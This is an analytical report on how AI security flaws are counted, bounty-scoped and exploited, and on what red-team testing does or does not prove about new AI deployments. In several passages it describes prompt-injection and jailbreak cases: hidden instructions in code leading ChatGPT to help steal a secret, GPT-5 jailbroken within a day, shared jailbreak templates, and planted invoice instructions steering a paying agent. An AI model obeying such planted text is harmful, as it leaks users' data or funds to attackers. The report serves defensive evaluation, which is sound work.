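Vendors mostly accept flaws that break a traditional security rule and exclude those where a model just produces the wrong text. Google excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that flaws in a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because the company can't fix them directly. These are reasonable grounds for not paying an ordinary bounty on every jailbreak. But the exclusions keep most jailbreaks out of the records, even though some of developers' most prominent security claims are about jailbreaks.

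Some vendors accept such reports through separate channels. OpenAI and GitHub have unpaid channels for AI problems, and Anthropic has its confidential bounty for universal jailbreaks. Even data theft can fall outside a vendor's scope. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists an October 2026 case in which hidden instructions in public code led ChatGPT to help steal a researcher's test secret from a private code repository. OpenAI closed the report as out of scope.

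The policies also lagged years behind the research and reported incidents. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. News outlets and others had reported AI incidents since at least 2012, but no policy in the sample mentioned AI until December 2018, when Tripadvisor's excluded the company's AI systems from its bounty.

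Piao and colleagues found a much shorter delay for prompt injection, which they say Asana, a maker of office software, accepted in 2020. This date is doubtful because people first used the term for attacks on language models in 2022. The study also gives two different months for the change.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention such flaws. The researchers also couldn't see private bounties or internal testing. Their figures show how much guidance vendors gave outsiders by August 2025, but probably understate how many AI flaws vendors were willing to fix.

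### Counts for 2025 and 2026

Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) gives the narrowest count. It covers flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations but excludes secondary products, such as website plugins with AI features. Fluency found four records for 2024, all for prompt injection, and 13 for 2025 by the time of the report.

The broadest count of disclosed AI vulnerabilities is in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company TrendAI by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues. They searched CVE records for keywords and had a language model check the results. They count graphics chips and their drivers as AI products, and flaws in them make up just over half of the total for 2018 to 2025. Many people use such chips for games, so a flaw in one may never affect an AI system.

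*The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), from Kaspersky, another security company, covers AI and language-model services. It draws on CVE records, GitHub's advisories and a Russian government database.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | Part of 2025 | AI frameworks and their implementations | 13 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | All AI-related products, including graphics chips | 2,130 |
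| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | Language-model tools and applications | 756 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | Agents | 263 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools | 95 |
| Kaspersky | Last quarter of 2025 | AI and language-model services | About 94 (from the tenfold rise) |
| Kaspersky | Second quarter of 2026 | AI and language-model services | 935 |

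The smaller categories in Girnus and colleagues' count overlap, so adding them up would count some flaws more than once. Some of the labels also look wrong. The count includes 102 flaws in MCP servers since 2018, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven would have to be older than MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024.

The two large counts can't be combined into a single series either. Girnus and colleagues found an average of about 530 flaws a quarter in 2025, more than five times Kaspersky's figure for the end of that year. Comparing their 2025 average with Kaspersky's 2026 figure would suggest that AI flaws had nearly doubled, while Kaspersky's own figures show a tenfold rise.

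The extra flaws in Kaspersky's count were less serious on average. The release, as republished by EngineerIT (2026), reported 119 critical flaws in the second quarter of 2026, almost five times the number at the end of 2025. The total grew tenfold, so the critical share fell from about a quarter to an eighth.

Counts also give equal weight to very different flaws. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) describes two that each have one CVE record. One, in Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, let users with permission only to read messages pin them to the top of a channel. The other, in the popular agent OpenClaw, could send a user's access token to an attacker's server.

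Most of the recorded flaws seem to be ordinary software mistakes. The main problems Kaspersky lists include weak access control, faulty login checks and injection, which mostly means that a program runs an attacker's text as a command. In Girnus and colleagues' data, the most common type is cross-site scripting, a decades-old kind of web flaw. Vendors exclude many of the models' own failures before anyone can record them, so these counts don't show that models are rarely at fault.

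### Which flaws attackers have used

The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It adds a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and users can take some clear action against it, such as updating. A jailbreak without a CVE identifier can't appear in the catalogue, however many people use it.

Between March and September 2026, CISA added at least six flaws in AI tools to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Four were in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. The one added in March let anyone run Python code on a Langflow server without logging in (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, 2026). CISA added another in May (GajShield, *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV*, 2026) and a third in July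 (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow*, 2026).

The flaw added in August also let attackers run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026). It affected versions up to 1.10.0, so customers who had updated only to 1.9.0, which fixed the March flaw, were still exposed.

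The other two flaws were in LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies send requests to different models. CISA added one to KEV in June (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities to KEV*) and the other in September (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). In September it also added flaws in Kestra and Starlette, which AI companies use but aren't specifically AI products.

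Skilled attackers have taken an interest in these tools. Kaspersky reports that an APT group (a persistent, often state-backed team of attackers) exploited Langflow in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this one of the first such cases involving AI technology. In the autumn, according to PointGuard AI, decoy servers recorded more than 1,700 attempts to exploit another Langflow flaw. These attempts show that attackers are looking for victims, but don't show whether they have found any.

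AI tools still make up a small part of known exploitation. AhnLab's *Attack Technique Trend Report for Q2 2026* (2026) counts 75 additions to CISA's catalogue in that quarter, across all kinds of software. Only two of the Langflow and LiteLLM flaws were among them. Kaspersky counted 935 new AI flaws in the same three months. Attackers may use some of these flaws later, and some attacks go unnoticed.

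### The doubling of all disclosed vulnerabilities

AI flaws became more numerous while the whole CVE list was growing unusually fast. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, analysed 304,028 CVE records published since 2018 for software in general. It found 39,638 records for January to October 2025 and 89,749 for the same months of 2026, an increase of 126%. Monthly records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

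The number of records has probably risen partly because language models have become good at finding flaws. Records that credit an AI system rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. These account for only about 4% of the overall increase, but most records don't list the tool used, so the real share could be much larger. The timing also fits this explanation. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity records from major organisations in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

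Lbath and colleagues infer that developers have gained more from the new tools than outsiders have. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, such as bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. More flaws have probably been found but not yet recorded. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers of outside software, who had fixed 165. Finders usually keep the details private until a flaw is fixed, so many of the rest may not have reached the public list.

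Attacks did not speed up in the same way. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days each year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend. The number of exploited flaws also grew far more slowly than the number of disclosed ones; AhnLab's 75 additions were about 27% more than a year earlier.

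The time to listing is an imperfect measure of the time to attack, because CISA may learn of an attack long after it begins. Lbath and colleagues also cite very different figures from the security company Mandiant. In those figures, the average time from a repair to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven in 2025, meaning attacks typically began before the repair. But most of that fall came before language models were finding flaws in real software.

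Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady interval. Defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using language models on a large scale. The records can't show which is right.

### How more searching produces more records

Suppose a program contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and 100 people searching for a year together have a 2% chance of finding each one. They find about 20, and the developer fixes them. The next year, 200 people search just as well. Each of the remaining 980 flaws now has a 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, chance of discovery, so they find about 39.

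The count has nearly doubled, although the developer added no flaws and the program is slightly safer. If 100 people had searched in the second year and a careless update had doubled the number of flaws to 2,000, they would have found about 40. Anyone who sees only the two yearly counts can't tell the safer program from the much worse one.

Doubling the number of people searching nearly doubles the count only while most flaws remain undiscovered. In a small program that experts have already searched thoroughly, the first 100 people might have had a 90% chance of finding each flaw, and another 100 would raise that chance only to 99%.

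Girnus and colleagues' count of AI flaws rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, when Google audited TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems. They call that spike artificial. They regard the 2025 rise as real because it extended across many kinds of product and didn't come from one company's audit. But the rise would be just as broad if many people had searched many products harder. In 2025, the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for AI infrastructure, and Girnus and colleagues note that new categories usually lead to a surge in discoveries.

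Lbath and colleagues' data on finders also suggest that search effort grew. CVE records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never been credited before. The number of finders grew 2.6-fold, while the number of records naming a finder grew only 2.1-fold, so records per finder fell. Finder counts measure effort imperfectly because they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing.

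### Other biases in the counts

The sources that count AI flaws don't give the number of products, the number of users or the hours people spent searching. Without these figures, a higher count doesn't necessarily mean worse security, since 1,000 flaws among 10,000 products would be a better record than 200 among 100. This matters most for new kinds of product. The count of flaws in MCP servers rose from zero to 95 in the protocol's first full year, when developers were building servers from scratch, so it would have risen even if each server had been as secure as older software.

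More people also look for flaws in well-known products. OpenClaw received more than 200 CVE records in the second quarter of 2026, the twelfth-highest number of any software project in Kaspersky's data. A little-known rival with the same weaknesses could have had none, though OpenClaw may well have been poorly secured. Girnus and colleagues suspect that Western databases also miss many flaws in Chinese AI products, because Tencent accounted for eight of the 35 AI reports to TrendAI's bounty programme.

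Incentives affect the figures in both directions. TrendAI and Kaspersky sell security products, so they benefit from large totals and steep growth. But a developer that publishes a record for every flaw can look worse than one that repairs flaws quietly. A buyer who chose the product with fewer records could therefore reward the less open company.

Some reports also exaggerate a flaw or invent one. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, an essay by a software maintainer, describes AI-assisted reports that assume the attacker has already broken in. One warned that an attacker who had stolen a program's secret signing key could run code on the server. The real breach would be the theft of the key, after which the program can't be expected to stay secure. In the second quarter of 2026, Kaspersky found that most published write-ups of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint were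 AI-generated accounts of problems that didn't exist, and that some came with malware.

Maintainers catch many bad reports before anyone issues a record, so bad reports probably distort the counts less than their number suggests. The quality of reports varies enormously between projects. Lbath and colleagues cite figures showing that about 5% of the reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid in 2025, compared with 97% in a later set of reports to the encryption project wolfSSL. By October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a large volume of high-quality reports, though he considered most of the flaws to be of low or medium severity.

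## Whether older software and ciphers became safer with time

Several researchers have studied whether operating systems and browsers become more secure with age, and their results conflict. People often expect older systems to be more secure because outsiders attack them, developers repair the flaws found, and fewer flaws remain each year. Yearly totals of disclosed flaws can't test this because they mix old products with new ones. The researchers instead used a better test, tracking the flaws in one release of a program and ignoring everything its developers added later.

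### Whether flaws run out

Suppose a developer releases a program with 200 flaws, and each has a 2% chance of being discovered in any month. People find about four in the first month. If the developer repairs each one without adding others, half the flaws are gone after just under three years, and people then find about two a month. If the rate of discovery stays level instead, there may be so many flaws that repairs barely reduce the total, or people may be searching harder every year.

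In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, presented in 2004 and published in 2005, Rescorla used a US government database of vulnerabilities to test whether the rate at which flaws were found declined as software aged. He grouped 1,391 flaws by the year of release of the earliest version they affected. Of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a significant decline. He also followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 from their release and found no clear decline in any of them.

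When Rescorla pooled all the flaws, discoveries fell with age, but pooling exaggerates the fall because a program released near the end of the study can't yet have any old flaws. Even so, the decline was slow. He gives the time for half the flaws to disappear as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while his fitted curve implies about 2.8.

He concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. Some of his samples were small, with only 39 flaws for FreeBSD. Still, he took the lack of a clear decline as a reason to put somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from attacks. He reasoned that if a program has a nearly endless supply of flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as a friendly researcher, and publishing it helps attackers exploit users who are slow to update.

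*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found the decline that Rescorla had missed. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and used its full source code history to work out when each flaw had been introduced. Of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the first version they examined. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data acceptably. Under that model, the expected rate fell from one old flaw every 20 days at the start of the period to one every 42 days at the end.

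By the model's estimate, about a third of the old flaws were still undiscovered after seven and a half years. Finding the first half of those that were discovered took more than two and a half years. The rate of reported flaws in new code varied between versions. The code added in one version had 33 per million lines, almost four times the rate in the original code, while the code added in another had none.

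The two studies more likely differ because of the systems they examined than because of the quality of their dates. OpenBSD's developers searched their own code for flaws, so flaws were more likely to run out there than in most systems. Ozment and Schechter had better dates, but the errors they identified in Rescorla's database make flaws look younger than they are. By Rescorla's reasoning, such errors should have made a decline easier to find, so they probably don't explain the difference.

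Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both. The rate in newly written code rose and fell without a trend, so the developers weren't reliably getting better at avoiding mistakes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the overall fall is partly due to people not yet having had time to find all the flaws in the latest releases. Half of the OpenBSD flaws they collected had lasted more than 477 days before they were repaired.

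None of these studies measured how hard people were searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people repairing flaws in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs, which suggests that such counts partly follow the available labour. For example, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was more than fifteen years old in 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory. The project then received far more attention, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 flaws, which had remained despite the library's age because few people had looked for them.

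New search tools can also expose flaws in old code. Lbath and colleagues found that during the 2026 surge in disclosures, people reported severe flaws at least a decade old several times as often as before. Language models could find flaws that people and older tools had missed in all that time.

### The honeymoon effect

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, measured the time between a new release and the first disclosure of an exploitable flaw in it. They collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, and matched them to flaws disclosed between 1999 and early 2008. If people found the easy flaws first, the first disclosure should have come soon after release and later ones at longer intervals.

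Clark and colleagues found that in 431 of the 700 releases (62%), the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. They call this early period a honeymoon and attribute it to attackers' unfamiliarity with the system. Someone who has found one flaw knows how the program is built, has tools that work on it, and may know what mistakes its programmers tend to make. News of the first flaw also attracts other attackers.

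A program can be in more danger some time after its release than when it is new. A new release still has all its original flaws, but at first few attackers know it well enough to find them. The danger can then rise even while the developer is removing flaws, because attackers are learning faster than the developer is making repairs. The absence of known attacks in the first three months is therefore weak evidence that a program is well made.

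Reusing old code shortened the honeymoon, the time between a program's release and the discovery of its first flaw. About 77% of these first flaws also affected earlier versions, so attackers had often had years to study the code that contained them. When the first flaw was in new code, the ratio of the honeymoon to the wait between the first and second flaws was almost twice as high. Access to source code seemed to matter less, since the median honeymoon was 115 days for open-source programs and 98 days for closed-source ones.

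The 62% figure overstates the effect. If people found flaws at random and at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second in half of all releases. For releases from 2001 and 2004, the shares were 50% and 49%. Researchers also often disclose several related flaws together, which makes the second wait short even if nobody has learned anything. Ozment and Schechter merged such groups into single flaws, but Clark and colleagues don't mention doing this.

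A honeymoon also depends on the developer having fixed the flaws attackers already know about. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the developer shipped the new version without repairing them. Including these cases reduces the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which eliminates the honeymoon.

If unfamiliar code protects a program, frequent changes might make it safer. In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues tested this on Firefox, which Mozilla offers in a version that gets new features often and one that changes more slowly. The faster-changing version didn't have more reported flaws than the slower one, and attackers needed time to exploit the newest code. This is good evidence that fast updates don't have to make a product less secure, at least when an experienced team maintains a mature program.

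### AES, SIKE and years of public attack

Age is better evidence of security for ciphers, the methods used to encrypt data, than for programs. A cipher's specification is short and doesn't change, so everyone who attacks it is working on the same thing. Academics also have a strong reason to publish a successful attack. Cryptographers therefore tend to distrust any cipher that outsiders haven't spent years trying to break.

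AES, the most widely used modern cipher, earned its trust through public attacks. In 1997, NIST invited designs for a new US encryption standard and received fifteen acceptable entries, which the entrants and other cryptographers attacked in public for about two years. NIST chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in 2000 and made it the standard in 2001. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key takes about 2^126 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key, and both are far beyond any computer. Programs that use AES still have flaws, and the cipher can't protect data if the program leaks the key.

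SIKE, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key, built on an idea from 2011. Its designers entered it in 2017 in a NIST contest for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key of SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997, which was already available when SIKE was designed.

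SIKE's eleven years without a successful attack were weaker evidence of security than the same period would have been for a cipher like AES. People designing and attacking AES could draw on long experience with similar ciphers. SIKE depended on a branch of mathematics that relatively few cryptographers knew well, so its record partly reflected how few people were equipped to break it. NIST's contest still served its purpose, because SIKE was broken before it could become a standard.

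Other methods also seemed safe for years and then failed quickly. *Blood in the Water*, by Clark, Blaze and Smith, describes the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method from 1978 by which computers prove their identity to each other. Gavin Lowe published an attack on it in 1995, and four more attacks followed in 1996 and another four in 1997. The hash function MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, also held up for many years before a series of increasingly serious attacks. These are hand-picked examples in a short position paper, so they can't show how often a long quiet period ends this way. But together with SIKE they show that a long record without attacks can end suddenly when someone has a new idea.

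### What would have to stay fixed

AES is the same cipher today as in 2001. An AI deployment consists of a model, its standing instructions, classifiers, tools and permissions, and a developer may change any of them within weeks. Even the date in a system prompt can change a model's output, according to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026). Strictly speaking, a record of failed attacks applies only to the combination of parts that people attacked.

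New models arrive quickly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) covers models from several developers released between August 2025 and May 2026. From a random day in that period, the median wait for the next release was 10.3 days. A customer who stays with one developer sees fewer changes:

| Developer | Model | Released | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
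| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |

Only one of these four gaps was as long as the older software's median honeymoon of 110 days. Safeguards can change even faster. For example, Anthropic added a new classifier to Claude Fable 5 just 22 days after launch.

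Such short periods of use leave little time to find and repair most of a model's flaws. In the earlier example, where each flaw had a 2% chance of discovery per month, people would find only about 6% of the flaws in 100 days. They can probably find a model's weaknesses much faster than that, since anyone can try thousands of prompts in a day. But the example also assumed that repairs add no new flaws, which is harder to achieve with a model because retraining can change its response to any input.

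Parts of an AI product can still become safer with time. OpenBSD's old flaws could run out because at least 61% of the lines in its latest version hadn't changed in seven and a half years, even though a new version came out every six months. The ordinary code around a model can also persist through new versions. For example, Perplexity can change the model in its Comet browser without changing the limit that stops the browser from opening files on a user's computer. Every failed attempt to get around that limit is then evidence about the same code. A developer who keeps such limits separate from the model and rarely changes them can build up a useful record of how well they resist attack.

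Customers can keep using the same version of an AI model for as long as its developer offers it, or indefinitely if they can download it. But an unchanged model lacks the improvements in later ones, and attackers keep learning, so a system becomes safer with age only if someone repairs the flaws that turn up.

### What carries over to the next model

Attackers often don't have to start again with each release, so a new model may not get a honeymoon. Much of what they learn is a method, such as developing a story over several turns or running a program that rewrites failed prompts, and they can apply it to a new model straight away. NeuralTrust jailbroke GPT-5 within about a day of its launch, as one would expect if the method was already familiar. Similarly, a fifth of the older software releases had a first flaw that was public before they came out.

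Attackers also learn from each other. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak templates in 2023 and 2024 and voted for those that worked. A user could add any forbidden request to a popular template. The votes show which templates people liked, but they are a poor record of how long each one kept working, since people could vote at any time and didn't have to test the same version of a model.

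Specific prompts carry over from one model to another less reliably than methods do. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes small models whose developers repeated the initial training on the same type of data. A jailbreak that worked on a model from one run didn't necessarily work on a model from another. The models had between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the result may not hold for those. The 40-fold increase in jailbreaking time that UK AISI found between two commercial models also suggests that attackers can lose some of their advantage.

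Some hardening carries over too. A developer can reuse its classifiers and train the next model on attacks that worked on the last one, and the falling success rates of planted-text attacks on Anthropic's models suggest that this helps. But the mixed results for Fable 5.1 showed that improvement isn't guaranteed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that separate training runs can produce different weaknesses. If so, a developer has to test each new model even when the data and methods are the same.

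This gives attackers an advantage at each release. They need only one old jailbreak to work on the new model, so the developer has to preserve every old protection.

No published study seems to have measured directly whether AI models have a honeymoon, a period after release before attackers find the first flaw, or whether it gets shorter with each version. In Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, every full success came in the last two days. That could reflect a honeymoon, but participants also needed time to work through all eight questions, which would produce the same pattern even if they learned nothing from one another.

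A proper study would follow several versions of one developer's model, using the same definition of a break throughout, such as a universal jailbreak. It would record when people first broke each version, when they broke it again, and how many hours they spent. It should also give each new version to two equally skilled groups, only one of which had attacked the previous version. If that group broke the new version much sooner, its familiarity with the previous version would be carrying over. To test whether hardening also carries over, the researchers could give the old and new versions to fresh groups of equal skill and compare how long each version lasted.

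## Should a new AI deployment be treated as unproven?

A new AI deployment has little or no record of its own, so a company deciding whether to use it has to rely on the developer's tests and on what happened to similar systems. One argument for caution runs as follows:

1. Attackers broke many earlier systems soon after release.
2. The new system resembles them in the ways that matter for security.
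3. The evidence its developer offers at launch would look much the same if the system were weak.
4. So nobody has yet shown that the system is secure.

Whether a new AI deployment should be treated as unproven depends more on the quality of its launch evidence than on earlier failures. Those failures only affect how likely people think the system is to be weak before they see its test results. Good enough tests could outweigh a bad record, and poor tests would leave even a completely new kind of system unproven. Treating a system as unproven does not mean that someone will break it.

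### How far earlier failures count

The claim that attackers broke many earlier systems soon after release is true but vague. "Broke" can mean anything from getting one forbidden answer from a chatbot to stealing a company's email, and "soon" can mean a day, as with GPT-5, or 14 months, as with the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

News coverage also favours broken systems over sound ones. If developers launch 100 systems and attackers break ten, a news reader may hear of ten failures and no successes. But UK AISI and the organisers of the 2025 public contest reported that every system they tested had failed at least once. Those systems aren't a random sample of AI products, but news coverage didn't determine which ones were included. The results support a narrower premise, that skilled attackers with enough time have broken nearly every system that relies on a model to recognise an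 attack.

A new system resembles those earlier ones if its protection also depends on the model's judgment. A buyer can find out by asking what would prevent harm if the model followed an attacker's text. If the answer is more training or another model that looks for attacks, the earlier failures are relevant, even though some recent models resist attacks much better than their predecessors. If ordinary code would block the harmful action, the earlier failures are much less relevant, and the buyer should look at how well similar code has held up.

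### What 1,000 hours without a break rules out

Developers sometimes report hours of testing without a break, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. If breaks turn up at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that 1,000 hours of testing find none is e^(−1000λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−1000λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/1,000

That is about 3 breaks per 1,000 hours.

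A popular product can attract far more than 1,000 hours of attack. If 10,000 people each spend ten hours on it, they put in 100,000 hours, and the bound allows anywhere from zero to about 300 breaks. To lower the bound to one break per 100,000 hours, testers would need to spend about 300,000 hours without finding a break. A team of 100 people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 18 months, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

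Even a bound of 300 is unsafe, because it assumes attackers will work the same way as the testers. Suppose the testers spent 950 hours rewording requests and only 50 planting text in shared documents. For planted text alone, the bound is 3 breaks per 50 hours, or 60 per 1,000, which is twenty times the overall bound of 3 per 1,000. The test sets no bound for methods that nobody tried, and adaptive attackers look for such methods.

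OpenAI found such gaps in its own testing of the Atlas browser. It trained an automated attacker that could try a planted text on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text several times before a final attempt. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

Attackers also learn from their failures and from each other, so the rate of successful attacks may rise. Testing can also overstate the risk, because expert testers may be more skilled than most real attackers, and a developer can repair flaws and ban abusive accounts. Nobody can tell from 1,000 hours without a successful attack which effects will be larger.

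### How much a passed test should change a buyer's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much new evidence should change a belief. The odds that a system is strong after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the probability that a strong system would produce that evidence and divided by the probability that a weak one would.

The numbers in this example are invented. Call a system strong if determined attackers would need more than 10,000 hours to break it, and weak otherwise. After looking at earlier systems, a buyer gives a new one a 30% chance of being strong, or odds of 3 to 7. The system then passes a static test that 99% of strong systems and 90% of weak systems pass. The new odds are

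(3/7) × (0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.47

which is a probability of 32%. The buyer has learned almost nothing. The table compares this result with an adaptive test that 90% of strong systems pass but only 10% of weak ones do.

| Result | Share of strong systems | Share of weak systems | Chance the system is strong (30% before the test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the static test | 99% | 90% | 32% |
| Fails the static test | 1% | 10% | 4% |
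| Passes the adaptive test | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Fails the adaptive test | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Repeating the static test would add little, because a weak system that has passed a fixed list of attacks will usually pass it again. A buyer's confidence after the test therefore depends almost entirely on their confidence before it. Someone who began with 80% confidence in the system would have 81% after the same result, so buyers who disagreed before the test would still disagree.

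Passing a real test can be weak evidence that a system is secure. Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 suggested a rate of about one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. A system with that rate would get through 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak 76% of the time, and a system ten times as resistant would do so 97% of the time. A buyer who thought there was a 30% chance of having the more resistant system should raise that estimate only to 35% after 1,000 clean hours. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also initially shown near-zero success rates for static attacks.

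Static tests and short bug bounties would therefore produce much the same results for a weak system as for a strong one, but an adaptive test can tell them apart if weak systems usually fail it. Developers' own adaptive tests don't always meet that standard, as the thirteen broken image defences showed, so a buyer should ask which other systems the same testers have broken.

### "Unproven" and "insecure"

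A system is insecure against an attack if the attack works on it, and one demonstration is enough to show this. It is unproven if the evidence doesn't yet show that it resists attack well enough, so even a strong system can be unproven at launch.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe that a system has failed, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break may not have happened yet. If "unproven" meant that someone might still break the system one day, every system would always be unproven, and the word would not help anyone choose between them.

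Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, also warned that this kind of caution makes security measures pile up, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify dropping one. He gives the example of using a different random password for every account, which limits the damage when one leaks but would require someone with 100 accounts to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

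His partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that evidence can count against it. A company can similarly call a system unproven for a particular use and decide in advance what evidence would be enough to change that. For example, it might let an agent read customers' emails once outsiders who know all its defences have spent 500 hours attacking it without getting any data out. The number of hours is a matter of judgment, but a system can meet the requirement.

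### A chatbot and an agent that can pay

How much evidence a company needs depends on what the system can reach. A shop's chatbot might have no tools and answer questions using only public product pages. Someone who jailbreaks it gets only text, so the shop risks embarrassment or a complaint about bad advice. The shop can reasonably release it after modest testing. A company needs much stronger evidence if its chatbot's model knows enough to help someone build a weapon, because text alone could then do serious harm.

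An agent that can pay invoices poses a different risk. David C says that a prompt injection can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Suppose attackers send the agent 50 invoices with planted instructions in a year, and each has a 1% chance of success. If each success costs the company £100,000, it would lose an average of £50,000 a year.

The company could instead have ordinary payment software limit the loss from each attack to £500, which would reduce the average loss to £250 a year. The limit would have to cover the total as well as each payment, or an attacker could get the agent to make 200 small payments.

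To get the same reduction by making the model harder to fool, the developer would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take about 60,000 attempts with no successes, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. By contrast, the company can check the payment limit in an afternoon by trying to exceed it.

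### Objections and replies

Most published attacks on assistants and AI browsers demonstrated flaws but had no known victim, which is a good reason not to worry much about the shop's chatbot. It is less reassuring for agents that can make payments, because harm can come years after people learn of a flaw. David C notes that security specialists first described SQL injection, an attack on databases, in the 1990s, but that such attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. He fears the same will happen with prompt injection. One precedent isn't enough to show that it will, but a quiet early period can be misleading, as it was with SQL injection.

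Older systems may be no safer than new ones. An older AI product that has never faced an adaptive attack is just as unproven as a new one. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes how one person, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at a single year's Pwn2Own hacking contest, despite decades of research on defence. Böhme argues that people should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. A company should therefore compare a new agent with whatever it would use instead, including a busy clerk who might also pay a fake invoice. The comparison may favour the agent, but the company probably knows roughly how often its clerks make such mistakes and what they cost, and has no such figures for the agent.

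Delaying deployment also has risks. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warned that defenders' use of agents might lag behind AI-enabled attacks. Attackers don't mind breaking the systems they enter, but defenders have to keep them running. Chismon suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often means advising a person rather than changing a system. He adds that researchers still need better ways to prove that these actions are low-risk. A company can follow his approach while treating an agent as unproven, because it can use the agent straight away for work where a failure would do little harm.

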